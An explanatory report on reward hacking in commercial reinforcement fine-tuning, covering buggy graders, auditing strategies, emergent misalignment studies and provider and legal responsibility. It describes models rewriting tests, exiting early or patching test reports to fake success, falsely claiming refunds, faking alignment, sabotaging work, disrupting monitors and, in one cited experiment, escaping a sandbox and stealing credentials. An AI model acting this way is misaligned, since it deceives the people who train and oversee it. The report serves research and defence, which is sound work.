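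Longer training gives a rare hack more time to spread. Olmo 3 32B, an open model, gave no answers that used such a hack, but Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same reinforcement learning, gave 13. AWS's GSM8K example on Bedrock ran for only 67 steps. A customer whose short run went well can't assume the same grader will be safe in a longer one.

Model families also differ in how easily they learn to hack a reward. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

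EleutherAI then trained several models directly on 371 examples covering 13 of the loopholes and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent.

Qwen's slow learning is surprising, since the smaller Qwen3-4B learned the LeetCode hack in every run. The variety of loopholes in EleutherAI's testbed may explain it. Each kind needs its own exploit, so a trick that works on one problem fails on many others.

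Variety doesn't always prevent hacking, though. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. Both reliably learned to hack, including on new tasks built differently from those in training. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a simplified mathematical model of training, suggests a reason. As tasks become more varied, any single trick earns reward less often, but the general strategy of working out what earns reward still works.

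How soon hacking becomes common also depends partly on chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with loopholes and noted when hacking reached half of the answers. Repeated runs with the same settings got there at different times, and a model that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer. Sampling more answers per problem made this happen sooner, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones.

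Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small runs and predicts when hacking will take over in a larger one. Its predictions of the typical step at which this happens were off by 11.3 percent. They then used it to choose an order of training problems that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking took over. This delays hacking but doesn't fix the grader, and it requires a way to recognize the hack.

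### Reversing the reward for a caught hack

Customers often have a better check than their grader, such as a full test suite or an expert's review, but can't afford to run it on every answer. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of these checks during training.

The first choice is what reward to give a caught hack. Suppose only one of eight answers passes the grader, and that answer is a hack. If the better check catches it and the reward becomes 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the update. If the reward becomes −1, the mean is −1/8, or −0.125. The hack is now 0.875 below the mean and the other answers are 0.125 above it. The standard deviation is still about 0.33, so GRPO gives:

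| Reward for the hack | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not caught) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

A reward of 0 cancels the push towards the hack, and −1 reverses it exactly. More generally, if a pass earns *a* and an ordinary failure earns *b*, the reward that reverses the push is 2*b* − *a*. A customer whose service accepts only rewards between 0 and 1 could give ordinary failures 0.5 and caught hacks 0. The advantages would be the same, because GRPO uses only the differences.

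This choice made a large difference on the LeetCode loophole. Li and colleagues started with a model that hacked in 24 percent of its training answers and trained it for 40 more steps, checking the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at each step. When a caught hack earned the same as an ordinary failure, 46 percent of the answers in the last ten steps were hacks, compared with 0.04 percent with the reversed reward. Treating caught hacks as failures stopped training from reinforcing them in the checked groups, but hacks in the other groups still earned full marks.

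### Which answers to check

Li and colleagues then kept the reversed reward and compared ways of choosing which answers to check. Each method could check about a third of the answers that passed the grader:

| Answers checked | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single passing answers, chosen at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups, chosen at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes | Close to 0 |

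Each range covers three runs. Hacking nearly disappeared within about ten steps when the checks started with the groups that had the fewest passes. This method also needed about half as many checks as the random methods, because fewer answers passed once the hacking stopped.

The average reward for hacking helps explain why random checks failed. If a hack earns 1 when missed and −1 when caught, and one hack in three is caught, hacking earns (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−1) = 1/3 on average, which is still more than the 0 an honest failure earns.

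Checking the groups with the fewest passes first works better because the rarest successes get the largest advantages. In groups of eight, checking a lone hack reverses an advantage seven times as large as checking one of seven hacks does. Groups with few passes also contained a larger share of hacks in the first five steps, when 55 to 63 percent of the targeted checks found one, compared with 44 to 46 percent when Li and colleagues chose groups at random.

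Random checks can also be effective if the penalty is much larger. Li and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code, where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic and can cheat by changing the target. Increasing the penalty to make up for the unchecked answers suppressed hacking, but the resulting models scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than those trained with targeted checks.

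Targeted checks also need to cover enough of the passing answers. On LeetCode, checking a tenth of them left hacking at 40 to 45 percent, while checking a fifth was enough. Both experiments ran for only 40 steps, so hacking might return later.

The method also depends on the better check being right. Zhang's generated tests would have been a poor choice for that check, because about half of the answers they rejected weren't confirmed errors. Giving each rejected answer a reward of −1 would have trained the model away from a lot of acceptable code.

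Before deciding which answers to check, customers also need to know how many in the group passed. A Python grader on OpenAI's service receives one answer at a time, so it can't count the passes. On Bedrock, the function would need to receive the whole group in one call. The method fits Tinker best, because the customer's own program does the scoring there.

### When the check makes mistakes

The LeetCode testbed's developers had earlier compared two ways to act on a detected hack. One was a penalty, which took away the reward for passing the tests, and the other was screening, which dropped the answer from the update. They also varied how reliable the detector was.

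With perfect detection, both methods worked well, and the trained models solved slightly more problems than models trained without the loophole. Screening left 0.9 percent hacks, compared with almost none under the penalty. One reason is that screening let through some correct answers that also replaced `run_tests`, so training continued to reward that behavior.

When the developers then made the detector wrong in 10 percent of cases, one run with the penalty ended in widespread hacking. Their scoring gave 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, so a missed hack earned 3.5 and a caught one 0.5. With 90 percent of hacks caught, the average was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, still more than the 0.5 for failing without hacking. Under Li and colleagues' reversed reward, a caught hack would score −2.5 on this scale, and the average would fall to −1.9.

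A larger penalty does more damage when the detector flags honest work. The developers also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a model judge. It caught about 85 to 95 percent of the hacks but was right about only half of all answers, because it flagged many honest ones. Penalizing the answers it flagged kept hacking down, but the models learned less about programming.

Two of the three runs that used this judge for screening ended in hacking. In one, the average answer grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. It missed a few hacks and screened out nearly everything else, so those hacks soon made up almost the entire update. A sudden change in answer length or in the share of dropped answers would be a useful warning for customers, even if the reward looks normal.

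Researchers also tried telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, then removing that instruction so that the model would not hack without it. Results varied widely from run to run, and some models still hacked in almost every answer.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions at Cursor

Dropping answers caused a different problem at Cursor, which makes a code editor. In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. It turns their interactions into rewards and can release a new version of the model about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two cases of reward hacking from this training.

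Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

Runloop's customers can likewise drop failed rollouts from the training data. That is reasonable when a machine crashes, but risky when the model's own output can cause the error, because a discarded attempt is better for the model than a below-average score.

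In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made to the user's code, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply.

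Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the broken tool calls. They argue that hacking is harder to hide in this kind of training because real users notice when the model doesn't help them. That is plausible when code doesn't work, but a user may see nothing wrong with a polite question, and the falling share of edits was visible only across many conversations.

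## Whether a reward bug can make a model misbehave elsewhere

The flaws in Cursor's rewards made Composer less useful but not dangerous. A faulty grader can also lead to a safety failure. It can reward harmful conduct on the customer's own task, which directly trains the model to behave that way. Or it can reward harmless cheating, and learning to cheat may then change how the model behaves on tasks the grader never scored. Experiments show that this spillover can happen, but their results differ on how often it does.

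### When the grader rewards the harm itself

Suppose a company trains a support bot in conversations with simulated customers, and the grader returns 1 if the customer closes the ticket and 0 otherwise. The bot can't issue refunds. If it hands a refund request to a colleague, the ticket stays open and the bot earns 0, but if it falsely says the money is on its way, the customer closes the ticket and the bot earns 1. When two of eight conversations contain this lie and the other six end in an honest handover, GRPO gives each lie an advantage of +1.73 and each handover an advantage of −0.58.

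This grader counts closed tickets correctly, so a programmer checking its code would find no errors. The harm doesn't require a surprising change in the model, because the model is only learning what the company rewarded. The tests that accepted a login endpoint without its security checks had the same effect. A company can look for this problem as it would for any false positive, by including harmful answers among the wrong ones it feeds to the grader.

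IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training scenarios that researchers built with exploitable rewards:

| Scenario | Setup | What models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | Harmful and harmless requests come in different writing styles | To behave safely when a request looks like a test, and unsafely otherwise |
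| Audited self-grading | The model reports whether its own answer is correct, and audits are infrequent | To claim success whatever the truth |
| Proxy metric gaming | The reward for a summary is its word overlap with a reference | To write summaries that score well but are less useful |
| Reward tampering | The model submits code inside a JSON object that also has a score field | To change the score |

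The models found nearly all of these exploits without being told to cheat. Two of the scenarios resemble ordinary customer graders. OpenAI's text-similarity grader also measures shared wording, and a customer's grader has the same flaw if it reads the score from the JSON object that the model fills in.

A model that had learned one exploit was generally better at finding others, and a second model trained on its answers also cheated more. IBM's article describes the exploits as general skills, but according to the abstract of the underlying paper, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, they transfer in "structured but limited ways". The abstract also reports that in several cases exploits learned through reinforcement learning persisted more than those learned by imitation. If a customer repairs a grader and continues training from the same weights, the model may therefore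 keep some of its tendency to cheat.

Cheating carried over in these scenarios. Whether it also leads to other misconduct, such as deceiving users or disabling safety checks, is a separate question.

### Rewarding wrong answers on purpose

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to imitate insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether a grader could have the same effect, even though a grader gives the model only a number and no examples to copy.

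The researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on questions about health, law and car maintenance, and on programming tasks. One model judge rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. They then asked each trained model 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

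The models rewarded for wrong answers became more misaligned as training went on, and this happened in many of the domains. The effect was much stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In their chains of thought, some models took on another character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona". OpenAI's researchers suggest that the original model has some representation of such characters, which would explain why so little information can bring one out.

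A customer could recreate this experiment with a sign error. If a grader returns the number of mistakes in an answer instead of the negative of that number, training rewards the worst answers on every task. Scoring one reference solution before training would expose the error. Most of the bugs described so far are milder, because the grader still rewards right answers along with some wrong ones. In supervised fine-tuning on mixtures of right and wrong answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers.

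The same paper includes a case much closer to a bug in a customer's grader. A model in the o3-mini family was trained on programming problems with a grader that didn't detect when the model changed the unit tests. By the end of training, the model hacked about 80 percent of the time. A second copy, trained on the same kind of problems with a stricter grader, almost never hacked.

Both copies scored 0 percent on the 44 questions, but the hacking copy did worse than the other on two other tests. It more often gave confident answers to questions that it could answer only with tools it didn't have, and it more often removed safety checks when doing so made a system more efficient. On a third test, which asked about events after the model's training data ended, the hacking copy did no worse.

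This result is good evidence of spillover because the two copies differed mainly in the grader used to train them. It also shows that a customer could ask a trained model dozens of questions about its values, get acceptable answers, and still miss a change in its honesty.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues studied even milder cheating in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on short conversations in which the assistant games the way its answer is scored, on harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the models went on to cheat at unfamiliar tasks, some of them more realistic, and to use more blatant hacks. Only some of the models also became misaligned in ways unrelated to cheating. The models learned by imitating examples that each contained a complete hack,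 whereas a model in RFT has to find one itself.

### What Anthropic's model did after learning to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the main evidence that hacks learned through reinforcement learning can lead to serious misconduct. They used real coding environments from the training of Anthropic's own models. Three hacks worked there:

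- **Early exit:** The program calls `sys.exit(0)`, which reports success before the tests have checked anything.
- **Always equal:** The program returns an object that claims to equal whatever Python compares it with.
- **Changed report:** The program adds a `conftest.py` file that marks every test as passed, as BenchJack's exploit did.

Anthropic's Claude models reportedly had great trouble finding such hacks unaided, so the researchers made sure the model knew about them. In one version of the experiment they described the hacks in the prompt, and in the other they first trained the model on synthetic documents that mentioned them. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), which repeats the study with open models, the documents alone didn't make Anthropic's model misbehave, and it did so only after reinforcement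 learning had taught it to use the hacks.

The model then misbehaved on all of Anthropic's tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. None of this earned any reward in training, where the model had only written programs.

Three remedies worked. Researchers could prevent the hacking itself, add more varied safety training based on human feedback, or tell the model during training that the hack was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misconduct mostly did not appear.

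Golechha and colleagues' explanation for emergent misalignment would account for this. They think the model generalizes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt permits the hack, using it isn't a bad thing to do, so the model has nothing to generalize from. The reverse also seems to hold, since The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the hack while rewarding it made the misbehavior worse.

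In Predibase's first kernel run, too, the prompt forbade PyTorch's own operations but the grader rewarded them. Customers who notice a hack often add a sentence to the prompt because that is quicker than changing the grader. Anthropic's evidence suggests they should change the grader first.

### The same experiment with other models

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on competitive programming problems with the same three hacks. As in Anthropic's study, the models learned of the hacks either from the prompt, which asked the models not to use them, or from about 70,000 synthetic documents. The table shows how often some of the trained models misbehaved. The rows for models that learned of the hacks from the prompt come from the institute's most misaligned runs of that kind.

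| Model | Source of the hacks | Malicious answers to general questions | Disrupts a monitor | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
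| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

The rates vary widely between tests and even between two runs of one model. The institute's overall score for the first Olmo 7B run is 12.8 percent, but it appears to have divided by six tests after dropping two of them as unsuitable for open models. The average over the remaining four would be about 19 percent, and most of that comes from the one test about framing a colleague.

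To find out how much of this came from the hacks, Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same environments with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to hack. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because the version that couldn't hack had also become more prone to misconduct. GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned when given both the documents and the prompt.

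Two of Anthropic's findings did not carry over. Reading the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so part of the effect in Olmo 32B may come from the documents. Permission to hack also did not clearly reduce misalignment. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different prompts, and the models trained with prompts that permitted or encouraged hacking disrupted the monitor and framed a colleague most often. They ran each prompt only once, and the LeetCode experiments with permission gave very uneven results.

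Yudelson and Ivanov's models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, learned to hack without documents or prompts that described the hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. In one kind of task, the researchers varied the tests to prevent any single trick from working everywhere, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs the tests' commands with a dummy that always reports success.

Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called hacking "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The models hacked less for a while, then resumed, and still didn't misbehave elsewhere.

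Both models did become broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them to imitate bad examples, so they weren't immune. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's documents had taught its model to see many separate tricks as one trait, reward hacking, with a bad reputation. A model that finds the tricks on its own may just acquire a set of habits. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, particularly for Kimi.

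Their result is the more relevant one for customers, whose jobs don't include documents about hacks. But Golechha and colleagues think the original training data of current models could easily have included text about such hacks.

### Whether models learn to seek reward as such

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user asked. Such a model behaves correctly as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests can't distinguish it from a model that follows instructions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

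They fine-tune two copies of a model on made-up documents. For the first copy, the documents say that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the second, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate:

gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second copy

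A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified which of the three each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. One test makes the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent when they said that it rewards honesty. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 points.

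The 87 percent was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents about finishing the task barely changed its behavior. The documents about honesty made it keep nearly all its promises. Its good behavior seems to have depended largely on what it expected would earn a reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained specifically to hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. This links reward hacking to a broader change, though not necessarily to malice. A model that had learned to satisfy graders might also exploit a bug in the next customer's grader sooner.

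*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect.

In the simplified model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training tasks make reward seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has since proposed a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether task variety has this effect in real training.

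Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic tried something like the extreme case by training one of its large Opus-class models on many production environments with exploitable rewards. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons. Anthropic considers the experiment a plausible picture of a real training run without its usual efforts to prevent reward hacking. The experiment is a warning for companies that train frontier models, but a customer fine-tuning a model on 1,000 invoices with one grader is doing something very different.

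### How much of this applies to a customer's job

In these experiments, misconduct grew with hacking. OpenAI's hacking model became more deceptive during training, and Golechha and colleagues measured most of their models just after hacking had peaked. Customers' runs are short, and a run that ends before a hack has spread will probably have little effect on the model's behavior elsewhere. But the LeetCode hack became dominant within about 100 steps, so even a short run carries some risk.

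Fine-tuning services often train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the original model unchanged. This seems to offer little protection against misbehavior spreading. Golechha and colleagues also trained adapters, including in the run where the model framed a coworker 65 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite earlier work in which even the smallest possible adapters produced a broadly misaligned model, though that work used imitation rather than reinforcement.

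The effect of a narrow task is harder to assess. If varied training leads to reward seeking, a single task with a single bug should teach the model one trick and little more. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models only memorized three hacks, and that more variety would have produced more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a model with one trick forms a simple picture of itself as a cheater, while a model with many tricks doesn't. Their evidence fits it, but Anthropic's production environments were probably at least as varied as theirs and led to far more misconduct. The studies also differ in their models and in what those models had learned beforehand, so comparing them can't settle whether a narrow task leads to less misconduct.

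Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that many grader bugs reward honest mistakes. A model that writes code with an error the tests don't cover isn't evading anything, and Zhang found that such rewards did little harm even on the task itself. In related work on supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on real human errors, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public code. As long as the models remained coherent, fewer than 1 percent of their answers were misaligned.

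By contrast, subtly wrong advice that GPT-4o had written on request caused broad misalignment, slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. It differs in several ways from the subtly wrong data that wasn't written on request, but one plausible explanation is that models pick up on signs of deliberate deception more than on wrongness itself. If so, a grader that overlooks a rare coding error is a much smaller safety risk than one that a model can satisfy only by doing what it knows the customer doesn't want. Replacing the test function or telling a customer about an imaginary refund would be examples of this riskier behavior.

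Customers also start from models that have had safety training, which weakened the effect in OpenAI's wrong-answer experiment. Varied safety training was one of Anthropic's three remedies. But a customer's training examples usually cover only the customer's task, so the job doesn't reinforce the earlier safety training.

If spillover occurs, it may be easy to reverse. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then completely removed the resulting misalignment with 200 harmless examples. They didn't report the same test for a model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, and IBM's results suggest that habits learned that way can be more persistent. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing what the model learns from detected hacks in separate weights and deleting those weights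 after training. In small models, this also removed hacks that the detector had missed. The training service would have to build in this method, since a customer who supplies only a grader can't control which weights change.

None of these studies took a model that an ordinary customer had trained on a commercial service with an accidental reward bug and tested it on unrelated tasks. A researcher could run a fairly simple experiment by training one model with AWS's published GSM8K grader, which rewards the first number in the answer, and another with a corrected version. The tests would need to cover deception and the removal of safety checks as well as general questions.

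A small study could still miss a rare effect. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 test conversations, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A support bot that misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations would almost certainly pass that test, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a million conversations with customers.

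## Whether providers should vet customers' graders

Providers are well placed to spot common grader bugs because they see many customers' jobs, while most customers see only their own. They can also sometimes stop a faulty model before anyone uses it. The large providers run safety checks, but the ones they describe cover the training data, the trained model or its later use, and don't test whether a grader rewards the right answers.

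### What providers check now

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If a model fails too often in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category it failed. A snapshot from a paused RFT job goes through the same kind of screening. OpenAI leaves customers to deal with reward hacking and advises them to try the model on representative prompts before deploying it.

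OpenAI also rejects some training files as unsafe, as customers report in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on its developer forum. Once a model is in use, OpenAI can classify requests by risk and cut off customers who keep sending dangerous ones. These classifiers were introduced with GPT-5 and currently cover biology and chemistry, so they would do little about an o4-mini model that misreads invoices.

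According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 here, so it is unclear whether RFT jobs on o4-mini and GPT-5 go through the same checks.

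Microsoft offers an API call that checks a grader's configuration before a job starts. It also shows customers the model's answers and their grades at each checkpoint, partly so that customers can notice reward hacking themselves.

AWS concentrates on how models are used after training. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated systems that look for violations of AWS's terms. When they flag a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer for an explanation or suspend access. An older version of the page mentions classifiers for harmful content that may also run on models fine-tuned in Bedrock. AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It tells customers to keep grader scores "non-exploitable" but doesn't explain how.

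Under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab may monitor customers' data and their use of Tinker, but it has no obligation to do so.

| Service | Grader | Training data | Trained model | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether it runs | Unsafe content | 13 categories of harmful output | Risk classifiers for GPT-5 and later |
| Microsoft Foundry | Whether the configuration is valid | Four kinds of harmful content | The same four kinds | Content filters |
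| Amazon Bedrock | Whether calls to it succeed | Format and length | No test described | Automated abuse detection |
| Tinker | Stays with the customer | Optional monitoring | No test described | Optional monitoring |

### A moderation grader that rewards missed threats

Suppose a company that runs an online forum trains a model to label posts as "harmful" or "not harmful". Its moderators have labeled 1,000 posts, 200 of them harmful. A programmer writes this grader:

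```python
def grade(sample, item):
    return float(item["label"] in sample["output_text"].lower())
```

The bug is that "not harmful" contains the word "harmful":

| Moderators' label | Model's answer | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | Yes | 1 |
| harmful | not harmful | No | 1 |
| not harmful | not harmful | Yes | 1 |
| not harmful | harmful | No | 0 |

Suppose the untrained model classifies 90 percent of each kind of post correctly. It catches 180 of the 200 harmful posts and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 harmless ones. Its average reward is 0.92, because every answer to a harmful post earns the reward, as do the 720 correct answers to harmless posts.

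With GRPO, the harmful posts have no effect on training, because every answer to them gets a reward of 1. On the harmless posts, each update makes the answer "harmful" less likely, and no update makes it more likely, so the model becomes less likely to call any post harmful. If it ended up flagging only the 60 most blatant harmful posts and two harmless ones, the average reward would rise to 0.998, but the model would let through 140 harmful posts instead of 20.

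The providers' current checks would probably miss this. The model doesn't write anything violent or hateful, so it could pass OpenAI's and Microsoft's tests of its output. Microsoft's data check might stop the job because a moderation dataset has to contain hateful and violent posts, but it could do that even if the grader were correct. AWS's classifiers might flag the same posts when forum users submit them, but AWS doesn't say that it compares those flags with the model's labels.

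### Who is legally responsible for a fine-tuned model

Legal responsibility for threats that get through on the forum is unclear, although the company that trained the model is the obvious party to blame. The EU AI Act itself doesn't settle who must comply after somebody fine-tunes a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission has tried to clarify this with guidelines.

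The EU AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. For gpt-oss on Bedrock, that would be OpenAI, although Amazon runs the training service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider in this sense only in exceptional cases, when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

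Customers often don't know how much compute that was. The law firm Freshfields explains that if they can't estimate it, they should use a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

An ordinary RFT job uses far less compute than either threshold. One pass through 1,000 tasks, with eight 2,000-token rollouts per task, produces 16 million tokens. Generating a token and then training on it takes very roughly eight operations for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the pass therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations (8 × 32 billion × 16 million). The lower threshold is about 8,000 times as high.

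A customer who crossed the threshold would have to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a faulty reward can affect a model. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, reports cases where fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities even though the dataset wasn't particularly large. Training with the buggy grader from the forum would take about as much compute as training with the correct one.

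The Act's separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, matter more to most customers. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies another company's system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring and credit scoring, but not moderating an ordinary forum.

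Even companies on that list have more time than the original law gave them. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes meant to make compliance easier (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Regulation 2026/1744 has since moved the deadline for most Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026.

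US state laws on frontier developers reach very few customers. California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes compute for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a very large company that fine-tuned a frontier model might count as a developer. But SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act also targets large frontier developers and severe harm. Neither law requires a training service to look for bugs in a moderation grader.

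### The case for leaving graders to customers

AWS and Thinking Machines Lab both hold customers responsible for the result. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions, advice and actions based on its AI services. Customers must also ensure that they comply with laws such as the AI Act. Thinking Machines Lab accepts no responsibility for the creation of fine-tuned models, and customers must cover the cost of any claim made against it over their fine-tuning.

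These terms settle who pays when something goes wrong, but anyone who thinks a provider shouldn't also look for bugs needs a separate argument.

The best argument against vetting is that only the customer knows which answers are right. For example, a forum user might quote a threat to report it. One forum wants such posts to stay up and another removes them, so the same reward could be correct for one customer and a false positive for the other. An outsider who tried to fix the grader could easily make it worse. The customer also has good reason to get the grader right, because it paid for the training and plans to use the model.

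Graders can also contain trade secrets. A bank's grader might encode the signs of fraud the bank looks for. Anyone who obtained the code could learn how to avoid detection, so the bank would want as few people as possible to read it. A provider's approval could do harm too if customers took it as proof that the grader was correct and stopped reading the model's answers.

These are strong reasons to give the customer the last word, but not to leave the customer without help. The programmer who wrote the forum's grader knows what the labels mean and still overlooked the substring. Finding such bugs takes knowledge of how graders fail, and a provider that runs thousands of jobs has more chance to learn this than someone writing a first grader. The forum's users, who would see the threats, also had no say in how carefully the company tested its code.

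Confidentiality limits what a provider can learn from customers' jobs. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technology. A provider that makes a similar promise could probably run a standard check within a customer's job, but might not be allowed to use a bug it found there to write a new check for other customers.

### Automatic checks that warn but don't block

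A provider could test each new grader on some wrong answers, look for known bug patterns, watch for odd error rates during training, and tell the customer what it finds. The customer could then fix the grader or continue. Microsoft's configuration check and its display of answers and grades are steps in this direction, but nobody seems to have argued in print that providers should do the rest. The main reasons to do so are that such checks require few resources and little knowledge of the task.

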